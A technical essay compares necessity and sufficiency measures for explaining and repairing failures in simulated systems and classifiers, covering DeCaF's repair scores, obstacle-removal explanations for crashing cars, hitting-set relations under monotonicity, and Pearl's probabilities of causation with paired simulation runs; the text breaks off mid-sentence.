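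A second option is to draw contexts from actual operating conditions, as in the third and fourth rows. The score then estimates how often the repair would work in service, unlike a score based on draws from the full ranges. One way is to take recorded runs, overwrite the changed inputs with the repaired values and simulate again. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) does this for a classifier by setting the feature in question to its target value in other data points. This preserves any dependencies among the remaining inputs, but the repaired values may be inconsistent with those inputs. A new system has no recorded runs to use. Random draws also seldom include rare conditions, even dangerous ones. If a condition occurs in 1% of runs, 50 random draws will miss it about 60% of the time.

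The tester can also stay close to the failing run. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) suggest keeping continuous features within a bounded region around their original values. They also interpret LIME, a popular explanation method, as estimating sufficiency from random samples near the input. Staying close makes sense for explaining one particular failure, because nearby contexts resemble it and are usually about as plausible. It would also help with AT1, where failures occur only near sustained full throttle.

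But the size of the region is arbitrary and largely determines the score. As the region shrinks, the test turns into the validity check. If the repaired run passes by some margin and the system responds smoothly, every context close enough to it also passes, and the score is 1. If the original run also failed by some margin, the baseline with failing values is 0, so every such repair looks perfect. As the region grows, the result approaches that of drawing from the full ranges.

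For debugging, the full ranges within the design domain seem the best default, because an engineer can learn from any context in which a repair fails, however rare. The failing variants are then more useful than the score. In the toy system, the only failing variant has a fast car on a wet road, which suggests adding a condition to the explanation, so that it says early braking works if the road is dry. With that condition, the repair passes in both remaining contexts. The score should not be read as a success rate in service, because a tester has to know the operating conditions to estimate that rate.

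### Inputs that depend on each other

Drawing the remaining inputs at random treats them as independent of each other and of the changes. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, writes that such independence is rare in practice, and distinguishes two kinds of sufficiency that differ when it is absent. A set of values is *weakly sufficient* for an outcome if the outcome always follows when all other variables respond in their usual way. It is *directly sufficient* if the outcome follows whatever values the other variables take.

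In Beckers's example, a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000. The total is 250,000, so the bank grants the loan, and the income and deposit are therefore weakly sufficient. But if the applicant hears that this income and deposit are enough and spends 20,000 of the savings, the total falls to 150,000 and the bank refuses. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient, because five times that amount exceeds the threshold even with no income.

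DeCaF's test measures a degree of direct sufficiency, since it sets the remaining control points without regard to the changes. Direct and weak sufficiency coincide in a simulator whose inputs do not influence each other, but they can differ when a person supplies the inputs. A driver who uses less throttle at the start may press harder later to make up the time. Independent draws include this behaviour only by chance. Recorded runs may also underrepresent it, because those drivers had no lost time to make up. To estimate weak sufficiency, a tester would need a model of how the driver reacts to the changes.

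Direct sufficiency rules out many useful explanations, so Beckers does not conclude that it is always the right standard. An explanation should instead list the variables that nobody may interfere with. In the loan example, the explanation would be that the income and the deposit are enough as long as the applicant leaves the savings alone. A repair could be conditional in the same way, for example less throttle at the start, provided that the driver does not compensate later.

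### Repairs that leave little or nothing to vary

If a repair changes every control point, no inputs remain to randomise. The 50 variants would be 50 copies of the repaired run, which has already passed the validity check. In a deterministic simulator they would all pass, and the score of 1 would add no new information. Ghazal and colleagues leave the score blank in such cases.

This happened to the nearest-neighbour repairs for the transmission and the adaptive cruise control. The failing test and its neighbour come from separate searches, which rarely arrive at exactly the same value for a continuous input. The chasing cars did receive a score, so at least some of their repairs left control points unchanged. The paper does not explain why, but searches for extreme behaviour may push inputs to the ends of their ranges, where two tests can easily share a value. The paper's average sufficiency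 for nearest-neighbour repairs comes from the chasing cars alone.

A repair that changes almost everything has a milder form of the same problem. If it changes nine of the transmission's ten control points, the test varies only one. A repair that changes a single point has to work while the other nine vary, which is usually much harder, so the two scores are not comparable. The baseline with failing values does not correct for this, because returning nine control points to their failing values will often make the run fail again, and the large repair will seem to make a great difference. Printing the number of varied inputs next to each score would help.

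A better remedy is to remove unnecessary changes before testing sufficiency. A nearest-neighbour repair may change a control point from 50.0 to 50.1, and the tester then holds that point fixed as part of the explanation. If undoing the change doesn't bring the failure back, the tester can drop it from the explanation and vary the point with the other inputs. A repair that changed all ten control points might shrink to two, leaving eight to vary. The smaller repair needs its own sufficiency test, because the changes that were unnecessary in the failing run may have been preventing failures in other contexts.

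## The same two words applied to the failure itself

DeCaF's necessity and sufficiency scores describe a repair. Other researchers apply the same terms to the failure itself, asking which features of a failing run were necessary for it to fail and which were sufficient. The same input can be sufficient in one sense but not the other. In the toy system, slowing the car is a fully sufficient repair because a slow car always passes. But high speed is not fully sufficient for the failure, because a fast car that brakes early on a dry road stops in time.

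### Scores for a classifier's output

Ghazal and colleagues adapted their scores from the work of Mothilal and colleagues on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as good and bad credit risks. Suppose a classifier gives the output y for an input in which feature x has the value a. Two probabilities describe how far that value explains the output:

- α = Pr(x = a is a cause of y, given that x = a and the output is y)
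- β = Pr(the output is y, given x ← a)

The arrow means that the tester sets the feature to a, whatever its value was before. Both probabilities are over a set of contexts. α measures necessity and β measures sufficiency. The symbol x can also stand for a group of features.

We can calculate both necessity and sufficiency for the toy car by treating "fail" as the output and the car's eight cases as equally likely. A value counts as a cause here if switching it alone turns the failure into a pass.

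| Value | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| High speed | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Late braking | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wet road | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three failing cases have a fast car, and slowing it prevents each failure, so α is 1 for high speed. Three of the four fast cars fail, so β is 0.75. Late braking occurs in two failing cases, but braking early prevents only the one on a dry road. Mothilal and colleagues use a broader definition of cause that lets the test change other features too. Under that definition α would be 1 for late braking, because if the road in the wet-road case were dry, late braking would make the difference there too.

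DeCaF applies the same ideas to the pass instead of the output y. Its sufficiency score is β for the pass, with the changed inputs as the feature. Its necessity test checks whether the pass depends on the changed inputs, using only their failing values as alternatives.

Computing α over all contexts is usually too expensive, so Mothilal and colleagues replaced the probabilities with two metrics. These rely on a counterfactual generator, either DiCE or an older method by Wachter and colleagues, which searches for inputs that flip the output. They ask the generator for n different counterfactuals for each of N inputs and count how many it finds:

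- Necessity = (number found when only x may change) / nN
- Sufficiency = (number found when every feature may change) / nN − (number found when every feature except x may change) / nN

The sufficiency is 0 if holding x fixed makes no difference to the search, and 1 if the search always succeeds with all features free and never succeeds with x fixed.

### The 2021 result on LIME and SHAP

Mothilal and colleagues used these metrics to examine LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that rank features by their importance to an output. They used 200 random test inputs and three datasets about income and credit, and tested each of the top three features separately. They requested between one and eight counterfactuals per input.

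In the German-Credit dataset, which has 20 features, none of the top three had a necessity above 50%, and the scores were often below 30%. Changing the other 17 features together almost always produced the requested counterfactuals. In LendingClub, the dominant feature was the loan grade, which the lender assigns. LIME ranked it first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature nearly always flipped the output when the generator had to find only one counterfactual, but the necessity score fell quickly as the number of counterfactuals required rose. Sufficiency was close to 0 in German-Credit and in the third dataset, Adult-Income, and stayed below 20% in LendingClub with DiCE. Mothilal and colleagues concluded that top-ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient.

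Some of these low scores follow from how the metrics work. The generator must find distinct counterfactuals, and a yes-or-no feature has only one other value. If the generator must find eight counterfactuals by changing only that feature, the feature's necessity cannot exceed 1/8. The loan grade has seven levels, so its limit is 6/8. The German-Credit comparison also sets one feature against 17.

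The sufficiency metric can differ greatly from β. Suppose that with x held fixed, 99% of contexts leave the output unchanged and 1% flip it. Then β is 0.99, but a good generator will find the 1% and the metric will be 0. A near-zero score therefore shows that the output can change while x stays fixed, not that it often does. A poor generator makes the score too high because it misses counterfactuals. Wachter's method often failed to find several different counterfactuals in LendingClub, and Mothilal and colleagues note that this raised the measured sufficiency. DeCaF avoids both problems because it draws the remaining inputs at random instead of searching among them.

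Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) also worked without the generator in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, changing feature values directly. They studied classifiers that use 35 attributes to predict whether a drilling site holds oil or gas. To measure sufficiency, they inserted the value being tested only into cases that had the other outcome, and counted how many switched. In the toy system, three of the five passing cases fail when the car is made fast, so high speed scores 0.6 instead of 0.75. The score is lower because it leaves out the cases that would have failed anyway.

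Halpern's definition of an explanation has a necessity clause and a sufficiency clause. Mothilal and colleagues said they were using this definition, but *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) pointed out that they had made the necessity clause stricter. Suppose three arsonists each drop a match in a forest where one match is enough to start a fire. Under Halpern's modified definition of cause, the cause of the fire is all three matches together. An explanation might name only two of them, because two matches are enough even in wetter forests where one is not. This explanation satisfies Halpern's necessity clause because the two matches are part of a cause, but it fails the stricter clause because they are not a complete cause by themselves.

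Chockler and Halpern also prove that Halpern's necessity clause is often redundant. Suppose the inputs do not influence each other, fully determine the outcome, and can be set to give a different outcome. Then any minimal set of input values that guarantees the outcome in every context satisfies the clause. The clause requires only that an explanation be relevant, which is much weaker than requiring that the outcome disappear without it.

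### Reproducing a crash and averting it

Research on failing simulations also uses "necessary" and "sufficient", but defines them by removing things from the scene. Elimelech and colleagues defined sufficient explanations for a simulated car that crashes on a track with obstacles. Yaacov and colleagues, many of them from the first group, added necessary explanations in a follow-up paper.

Let N be the set of all obstacles in the failing run. For any part A of N, let F(A) mean that the car fails in the same way when only the obstacles in A are on the track. F(N) is true because N is the original scene.

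- A *sufficient explanation* is a set A for which F(A) is true, and no smaller part of A has this property.
- A *necessary explanation* is a set B for which F(N without B) is false, and no smaller part of B has this property.

The papers use one variable per obstacle, equal to 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if it is not, and an outcome variable O that equals 1 if the original failure occurs. The empty track is u₀ and the full scene is u₁. For V to be a sufficient explanation, putting its obstacles on the empty track must reproduce the failure, written (M, u₀) ⊨ [V ← 1](O = 1). For V to be a necessary explanation, removing its obstacles from the full scene must prevent the failure, written (M, u₁) ⊨ [V ← 0](O = 0).

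In Yaacov and colleagues' example, the car crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation because they reproduce the crash by themselves, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't avert the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are still there. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 does avert it, so {1, 3} is a necessary explanation, although those two obstacles could not reproduce the crash without the others.

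An engineer who wants more examples of a rare crash can keep a sufficient explanation and vary the rest of the scene, while one who wants to prevent the crash needs a necessary explanation. Keeping a sufficient explanation does not guarantee a crash, so each new scene still needs its own simulation. Yaacov and colleagues describe such an explanation as enough "even if all other elements are changed or removed", but their formal definition tests only what happens when those elements are removed.

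Both definitions also require a way to remove something. A tester can leave out an obstacle or replace some of an image classifier's input pixels with a black patch. But a track always has a shape, so Elimelech and colleagues hold the shape fixed and treat it as an unstated part of every explanation. The transmission's throttle is also hard to remove, because a throttle of zero is still an input with its own effects. A tester would have to justify choosing zero as the neutral value.

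### Why the type of failure matters

Elimelech and colleagues show why defining the outcome as only pass or fail gives wrong explanations. In one of their scenes, the car crashes, and after they remove the second obstacle, it crashes somewhere else. A pass-or-fail definition would count the remaining obstacles as sufficient for the original crash, although they produce a different one.

Comparing whole trajectories would be too strict. Removing almost any obstacle that the car can detect shifts its path slightly, so hardly any smaller scene would reproduce exactly the same run. Elimelech and colleagues therefore group similar failures into types that the user defines. For the car, they suggest grouping crashes by the obstacle it hits.

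With this grouping, a necessary explanation guarantees only that the car avoids the original crash, so a tester who wants the car to finish the track must check for that separately. Grouping by obstacle also creates a trivial answer, because removing obstacle 6 always prevents a crash into obstacle 6. Yaacov and colleagues consider this answer uninteresting, and in their experiments they don't let the algorithm remove the obstacle that the car hit.

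### Obstacles the car never saw

A car that crashes early never observes the obstacles further along the track, so they cannot have caused the crash. They could still enter an explanation by accident. If the tester removes the obstacles near the start, the car may drive on and hit a later one, which would then seem sufficient for a crash. Checking the type of failure excludes many of these cases. Elimelech and colleagues also require that explanations contain only obstacles the car observed in the failing run.

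The exhaustive search leaves the unobserved obstacles on the track because they can still rule out a candidate. If a candidate set would reproduce the original crash on an otherwise empty track, the car might still hit one of the unobserved obstacles first, and the search would then reject that candidate.

The exclusion is less convincing for necessary explanations. Suppose obstacle 1 diverts the car into obstacle 6. Without obstacle 1, the car would take another route and meet obstacle 4, which it did not observe in the failing run, and obstacle 4 would also divert it into obstacle 6. Obstacle 4 did not cause the original crash, but a tester who leaves obstacle 6 in place has to remove both 1 and 4 to keep the car from hitting it. A search restricted to observed obstacles would miss this set. The problem does not arise in the experiments by Yaacov and colleagues, because the car observes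 every obstacle in the scenes they use.

### Comparing the tests

The table lists what each test does and which result counts in favour of the explanation.

| Test | Starting run | What the tester alters | What stays the same | Favourable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of a repair | failing run | changed inputs, to new values | remaining inputs | pass |
| Necessity of a repair (DeCaF) | repaired run | some changed inputs, back to failing values | other changes and remaining inputs | failure |
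| Sufficiency of a repair (DeCaF) | repaired run | remaining inputs, at random | changed inputs | pass |
| Necessity of a classifier feature | original input | the feature | all other features | different output |
| Sufficiency of a classifier feature | original input | all other features | the feature | same output |
| Necessary explanation of a failure | failing run | the explanation, by removal | all other elements | failure averted |
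| Sufficient explanation of a failure | failing run | all other elements, by removal | the explanation | same failure |

A necessary explanation must be both valid and minimal. Removing obstacles changes the inputs, and the change is a valid repair if the car then passes. It is minimal if no smaller removal averts the failure, so putting back any of the removed obstacles brings the failure back. Minimality is stricter than DeCaF's necessity test, which undoes one input variable at a time, and it would reject the repair with three lane changes in the four-lane example.

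DeCaF's sufficiency score measures whether a repair keeps working in other scenes, which neither kind of explanation shows. A necessary explanation shows that removing an obstacle prevents the failure in one scene, with every other obstacle left in place. A sufficient explanation involves other scenes, but it concerns whether the failure recurs in them. For example, late braking is a necessary explanation of the failure in case 2 of the toy system, but the engineer can't learn from this that early braking doesn't help a fast car on a wet road.

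Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, use the same two definitions for images. They extend sufficient explanations to several contexts by covering the rest of the image in different ways, but write that necessary explanations have no natural extension of this kind. One difficulty is that changing the context can prevent the failure by itself. In the car example, if a tester removes obstacles 1 and 3 and rearranges the others, the original crash will usually be absent, but it would usually have been absent with obstacles 1 and 3 in place too. Such a test would need a base rate for comparison, as DeCaF's sufficiency score does.

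*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) contains the closest formal match to DeCaF's sufficiency. It defines a change as weakly valid if the new values change the outcome of one particular input, and strongly valid if every input with those values has an outcome different from the original. In the paper's example, a classifier selects an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it selects the cinema for a friend who likes reading and the mountains for one who likes skiing, so changing the activity to skiing is weakly valid. The change isn't strongly valid, because the classifier also selects the cinema for a skier on a mild day. Skiing avoids the cinema at two of the three temperatures, which would give it a sufficiency score of 0.67 if all three were equally likely. A score of 1 over all contexts is equivalent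 to strong validity. Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods guarantee only weak validity.

Their terms add to the confusion over names. They call new values that change the outcome a "sufficient reason" against that outcome, even when the change is only weakly valid. They call values in the original input a "necessary reason" if replacing them changes the outcome no matter what the replacements are. The choice of replacement matters for a throttle, which has many settings, but not for an obstacle that can only be present or absent. If a run fails at a throttle of 80 and would also fail at 79, the value 80 is not a necessary reason for the failure, even though a throttle of 20 would prevent it.

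### Deducing one kind of explanation from the other

Yaacov and colleagues state that neither kind of explanation can be deduced from the other. This is true of single explanations. Someone who knows only that {3, 5, 6} reproduces the crash can't deduce whether removing obstacle 3 would avert it. Removing it would not, because {1, 5, 6} also reproduces the crash.

A failure is monotonic if adding elements never removes it, so if F(A) is true, then F is also true for every larger set that contains A. For a monotonic failure, a complete list of the sufficient explanations determines all the necessary ones, and vice versa. The necessary explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient ones, where a *hitting set* is a set that shares at least one member with every set on a list.

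The proof takes two steps. Let B be any set of obstacles that a tester might remove.

1. Suppose B shares no obstacle with some sufficient explanation A. After the removal, all of A is still on the track. A alone reproduces the failure, and by monotonicity the other remaining obstacles cannot prevent it. So removing B does not avert the failure.
2. Suppose removing B does not avert the failure. Then the remaining obstacles reproduce it, and they contain a minimal set that does so. That set is a sufficient explanation, and it shares no obstacle with B.

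Removing B therefore averts the failure exactly when B is a hitting set of the sufficient explanations, and the minimal hitting sets are the necessary explanations. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, the sufficient explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the necessary ones.

In case 1 of the toy system, the elements of the failing run are high speed, late braking and a wet road. Removing an element means switching it to its opposite. The car fails if it is going fast and either brakes late or is on a wet road. Adding one of these elements never turns a failure into a pass, so the failure is monotonic.

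| Kind of explanation | Complete list |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | {high speed, late braking}, {high speed, wet road} |
| Necessary | {high speed}, {late braking, wet road} |

High speed is in both sufficient explanations, so it is a hitting set by itself. A hitting set without high speed needs late braking for one explanation and the wet road for the other. These two necessary explanations correspond to the minimal repairs found earlier, which were to slow the car, or to brake early on a dry road. The list of sufficient explanations has to be complete, because if it contained only {high speed, late braking}, we would wrongly infer that early braking by itself averts the failure.

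Suppose the crash into obstacle 6 is monotonic and its only sufficient explanations are {3, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6}. Then its necessary explanations are {1, 3}, {5} and {6}. Yaacov and colleagues mention {1, 3} and the trivial {6}, but not {5}. Either one of the two assumptions is false, or removing obstacle 5 alone also averts the crash, which would be a smaller change than removing 1 and 3. A single simulation without obstacle 5 would show which.

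This relation predates its use in explaining AI systems. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces it to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves a version for classifiers, where a "why" explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output, and a "why not" explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the output. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) uses the relation to explain neural networks that act repeatedly in an environment, because computing "why not" explanations first is often quicker.

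The elements can also be faulty parts of the system. Dimitrova, Majumdar and Prabhu, in *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems*, describe three components that share a battery and may together use at most 31 units of energy per step. The first uses 6 units, as planned. The second uses 20 instead of its permitted 12. The third should cut its use to compensate but keeps using 7, so the total is 33. Correcting the second component would lower the total to 25, and correcting the third would lower it to 27. Either correction would prevent the overload, so each faulty component is a necessary explanation by itself. The overload occurs only if both misbehave, so the two together are the sufficient explanation. Instead of "necessary" and "sufficient", Dimitrova and colleagues speak of sets that can mitigate a fault and sets that manifest it.

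### When an extra obstacle prevents the crash

The relation can fail if adding an obstacle prevents a crash. Suppose a car drives straight into obstacle 3 on an otherwise empty track. Adding obstacle 2 makes the car swerve left and pass safely. Adding obstacle 1 as well blocks the left side, so the car stays in the middle and hits obstacle 3.

| Obstacles on the track | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 | crash |
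| 1, 3 | crash |
| 2, 3 | pass |
| 1, 2, 3 | crash |

The last row is the failing run. Obstacle 3 alone reproduces the crash, so {3} is the only sufficient explanation and its only minimal hitting set is {3}. But {1} is also a necessary explanation, because the car passes if we remove obstacle 1. We would miss {1} if we derived the necessary explanations from the sufficient one. The reverse derivation also fails. The minimal hitting set of {1} and {3} is {1, 3}, which isn't a sufficient explanation because obstacle 3 is enough without obstacle 1.

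Neural networks do behave like this. Kelly and Chockler took an image that a classifier labels "ladybug" and found a small set of its pixels that gets the same label on its own. Adding 10 or 20 more pixels from the image (the paper gives both numbers) changes the label to "adolescent newt". A neural network that steers a car could respond just as unpredictably to an extra obstacle.

Monotonicity is even less likely to hold when we distinguish types of failure. In the scene where Elimelech and colleagues removed the second obstacle, the car had one crash with that obstacle and a different crash without it. Putting the obstacle back removes the second crash, but the car still fails. If we recorded only pass or fail, this would not count as a violation of monotonicity, but we would also be treating the two crashes as the same failure.

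In *Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues explicitly assume that the systems they diagnose are monotonic, meaning that additional faults never restore a requirement that other faults have violated. They note that without this assumption, the absence of a fault can be a cause of the violation, and their definition considers only faults that are present. In the obstacle example, the car hits obstacle 3 on an otherwise empty track partly because obstacle 2 is absent, and no set of present obstacles can express that cause.

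A stricter definition of sufficiency makes the relation hold for every system. A set of obstacles is *robustly sufficient* if it reproduces the failure no matter which other obstacles from the failing run are present. If a set A is not robustly sufficient, some scene containing all of A does not produce the failure. Removing the obstacles missing from that scene averts the failure, so they contain a necessary explanation that shares no obstacles with A. Conversely, if A shares no obstacles with some necessary explanation B, removing B averts the failure but leaves all of A on the track, so A is not robustly sufficient. The minimal robustly sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the necessary explanations, and vice versa. In the example, the necessary explanations {1} and {3} give the robustly sufficient set {1, 3}, and the car does crash whenever obstacles 1 and 3 are both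 present, with or without obstacle 2.

The classifier version needs no assumption of monotonicity for the same reason. A "why" explanation has to guarantee the output for all values of the other features, so adding features to it cannot undo the guarantee. The definition by Elimelech and colleagues requires checking only the scene in which all other obstacles are gone. Testing a candidate therefore takes one run instead of one for every combination of the other obstacles, but the definition loses the general link to necessary explanations.

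Even if the failure may not be monotonic, an engineer can still use a list of sufficient explanations to choose which obstacles to try removing. A minimal hitting set is a good first guess because it includes at least one obstacle from every listed explanation. One simulation without those obstacles shows whether removing them averts the failure.

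## The probabilities behind the scores

In 1999, Judea Pearl gave "necessary" and "sufficient" another meaning, as probabilities that one event caused another. Statisticians use these probabilities to ask, for example, how likely it is that a drug caused a patient's death. To apply them to a repair, let X be 1 if a run has the change and 0 if the inputs it would change keep their failing values. Y is the run's verdict, Y₁ is the verdict it would have with the change, and Y₀ is the verdict without it. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) supplies the definitions below.

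- The *probability of necessity* is PN = P(Y₀ = fail | X = 1, Y = pass). Among runs that have the change and pass, it is the share that would fail without the change.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is PS = P(Y₁ = pass | X = 0, Y = fail). Among runs that lack the change and fail, it is the share that would pass with it.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is PNS = P(Y₁ = pass and Y₀ = fail). Among all runs, it is the share that would pass with the change and fail without it.

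When all four contexts in the toy system were equally likely, the pass rate was 0.75 with early braking and 0.50 with late braking. Braking early instead of late changes the verdict in only one context, a fast car on a dry road, so PNS is 1/4. PN is 1/3 because one of the three contexts that pass with early braking would fail with late braking. PS is 1/2 because one of the two contexts that fail with late braking would pass with early braking.

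### How they differ from the repair scores

Early braking has a sufficiency score of 0.75 but a PS of 0.5, because the score covers all contexts while PS leaves out those in which the car would have passed anyway. Let p, the sufficiency score, be the pass rate with the change, and let q be the pass rate without it. If the change never causes a failure, then p = q + (1 − q) × PS, which for early braking is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The score equals PS if no run passes without the change, or if a run's chance of passing with the change does not depend on whether it would have passed without it. Neither condition holds for the toy car.

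PS is closer to the validity check. It is the share of failing runs for which a given change is a valid repair. Tian and Pearl mention troubleshooting as an application, where someone sees a fault and wants to know whether a particular action would fix it. DeCaF's success rate is similar, as the share of failing inputs for which the program finds a valid repair. But the program can choose a different change for each failure, so its success rate measures the quality of the search rather than the quality of a single change, which PS measures.

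The necessity score and PN both start from runs that pass with the change in place, but they use different runs. Early braking has a necessity score of 1 because it is a valid repair only for a fast car on a dry road, and that car fails without it. PN is 1/3 because it also covers slow cars, which pass with or without early braking. To estimate PN, a tester would have to apply one change to a fair sample of contexts, keep the runs that pass, and undo the whole change in each. Ghazal and colleagues instead undo part of each repair and average over different repairs.

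### Why pass rates are not enough

A change can turn a failing run into a pass, turn a passing run into a failure, leave a pass unchanged, or leave a failure unchanged. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the corresponding individuals compliers, defiers, always-takers and never-takers. For a repair, it is simpler to speak of contexts that the change helps, contexts that it harms, contexts that pass either way, and contexts that fail either way.

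The helped contexts and those that pass either way add up to p. The harmed contexts and those that pass either way add up to q. Subtracting one from the other gives

p − q = (share helped) − (share harmed).

An experiment that measures only p and q therefore gives the difference between the two shares but not either share. In the four-lane example, the first lane change helps in half of the contexts and harms in the other half, so both pass rates are 0.5, PNS is 0.5, and PN and PS are 1. A change that has no effect on a system with a pass rate of 0.5 produces the same two rates, but its PNS, PN and PS are all 0.

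In medicine, no experiment can tell such cases apart, because each patient either receives the treatment or does not. Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021) note in *Causes of Effects* that this limits even experiments on very specific groups of patients. Xie and Li (2026) note in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* that randomising the treatment does not help either. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that data can refute some claims about how often patients recover with or without a treatment, but not claims about how the two outcomes go together in the same patient. Studying more patients would make the estimates of p and q more precise but would not remove this limitation.

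A tester who draws separate sets of random contexts for runs with and without the change has the same problem, although it could have been avoided with a simulator.

### The Tian-Pearl bounds

Pass rates still limit what the three probabilities can be. The share helped equals p − q plus the share harmed, and the share harmed cannot be negative, so PNS is at least p − q. Every helped context passes with the change and fails without it, so PNS cannot exceed p or 1 − q. Together:

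max(0, p − q) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

Tian and Pearl proved that no one can narrow these bounds without further data or assumptions. If the tester assigns the change independently of the context, PN = PNS/p and PS = PNS/(1 − q), so dividing the bounds on PNS by p and by 1 − q gives the bounds on PN and PS, respectively.

If the change also never does harm, an assumption known as *monotonicity*, the bounds become exact values:

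- PNS = p − q
- PN = (p − q)/p
- PS = (p − q)/(1 − q)

Early braking meets both conditions. The formulas give 0.25, 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 and 0.25/0.5 = 1/2, the same values as counting cases.

Suppose a repair raises the pass rate from 0.90 to 0.98. PNS must then lie between 0.08 and 0.10. The table shows what each extreme would mean for 1,000 contexts.

| | No harm | Most harm possible |
|---|---|---|
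| Helped | 80 | 100 |
| Pass either way | 900 | 880 |
| Fail either way | 20 | 0 |
| Harmed | 0 | 20 |
| PNS | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| PN | 0.082 | 0.102 |
| PS | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All three probabilities are higher in the right-hand column, where the change causes 20 new failures. A high PS is therefore no evidence that a change is safe, and a tester should report the share harmed alongside PS. PN is low in both columns because 90% of runs pass even without the repair, so most runs that pass with it did not need it.

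Assuming no harm when there is some can make the PNS estimate badly wrong. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, a population has two groups of equal size with different ancestry. Vaccination raises survival from 20% to 75% in one group and lowers it from 60% to 25% in the other. Overall, survival rises from 40% to 50%, so the no-harm formula gives a PNS of 0.10. But at least 55% of the first group must benefit, which is 27.5% of the population, so the true PNS is at least 0.275.

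### Correcting a sufficiency score for its baseline

The formula for PS also corrects a sufficiency score for its baseline. It divides a repair's improvement over the baseline by the largest possible improvement. A repair with a score of 0.98 and a baseline of 0.90 achieves 0.08 of a possible 0.10, so its corrected score is 0.8. A useless change gets 0, however high its pass rate. Epidemiologists call the same quantity the relative difference, and the psychologist Cheng calls it causal power. If the change may do harm, the corrected score is only a lower bound on PS.

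The baseline should use the failing values, because PS compares the repaired values with a definite alternative. If the changed inputs vary at random instead, the baseline for early braking is 0.625 and the corrected score is (0.75 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 1/3. This is the fraction of failing cases that pass when braking is set to early, since three of the toy system's eight cases fail and the change fixes one of them. One of the other two already has early braking, so the change cannot help it.

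The correction becomes unreliable as the baseline approaches 1, because it divides by a very small number. In the example, a baseline of 0.95 instead of 0.90 would lower the corrected score from 0.8 to 0.6, and a tester with few runs could easily confuse the two baselines. For the speed requirement AT1, the score and both baselines are close to 1, so the formula nearly divides zero by zero.

### Narrowing the bounds with recorded runs

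Data on people who choose for themselves may narrow the bounds. In an example by Li and Pearl, 53% of people stay healthy when researchers assign them a vaccine and 48% when researchers withhold it. These results alone put PNS between 5% and 52%. When people choose for themselves, only 20% stay healthy. Vaccinating everyone would raise this to 53%. The additional healthy people must be ones who chose not to be vaccinated and fell ill, so the vaccine would help at least 33% of the population. A similar argument lowers the upper bound to 41%.

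Recorded drives could play the same role for a driving system, since the drivers chose when to brake. The tester would need to know how often the drivers braked early or late and how often a failure followed in each case. The recordings and the simulations would also have to cover the same mix of conditions.

### Running each context twice

Separating the contexts into groups also narrows the bounds, because p and q often differ between groups. In the example with two ancestries, the bounds are 0.10 and 0.50 for the whole population, 0.55 and 0.75 for the group that benefits, and 0 and 0.25 for the other group.

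A simulator can make the groups as small as a single context. When every input is fixed, a deterministic system either passes or fails, so p and q are each 0 or 1. The upper and lower bounds are then equal, and PNS is 1 if the change helps in that context and 0 otherwise. A tester can find out which by running the context twice:

1. Choose the change, and record both its repaired values and the failing values.
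2. Draw a context from a stated distribution. If the simulator uses random numbers, choose those as well.
3. Run the system with the repaired values and record the verdict.
4. Reset the simulator, restore the failing values, keep the context and the random numbers, and run it again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many contexts, and count how many the change helps, how many it harms, and how many pass or fail either way.

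PNS is the number helped divided by the number of contexts. PN is the number helped divided by the number that pass with the change, and PS is the number helped divided by the number that fail without it. For a sufficiency test with 50 contexts, calculating these takes 100 runs instead of 50, because each context is run both with and without the change. The paired runs also show the tester which contexts were harmed, which the two pass rates alone don't identify.

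Pairing usually makes the estimate of p − q more precise as well. The variance of the estimated difference over M pairs is

(Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)) / M,

where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. With pass rates of 0.98 and 0.90, separate contexts give a variance of 0.1096/M. Paired contexts give 0.0736/M if the change never harms, so a tester needs about a third fewer runs for the same precision. If the change does as much harm as the bounds allow, pairing slightly raises the variance, to 0.1136/M.

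The design assumes the tester can reset the simulator completely, so that nothing from one run affects the next. It also assumes the context does not react to the change, as a driver making up lost time would. Simulators that use random numbers are harder to test this way, because each number has to serve the same purpose in both runs.

### Why the same seed may not be enough

Programs usually get their random numbers from a generator that produces a fixed sequence from a starting value, the seed. Two runs with the same seed get the same sequence but may use it differently. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated epidemic. The program draws a number to decide whether person 1 becomes infected and, if so, draws another to set the incubation time. It then draws a number for person 2, so which number in the sequence person 2 gets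 depends on whether person 1 was infected.

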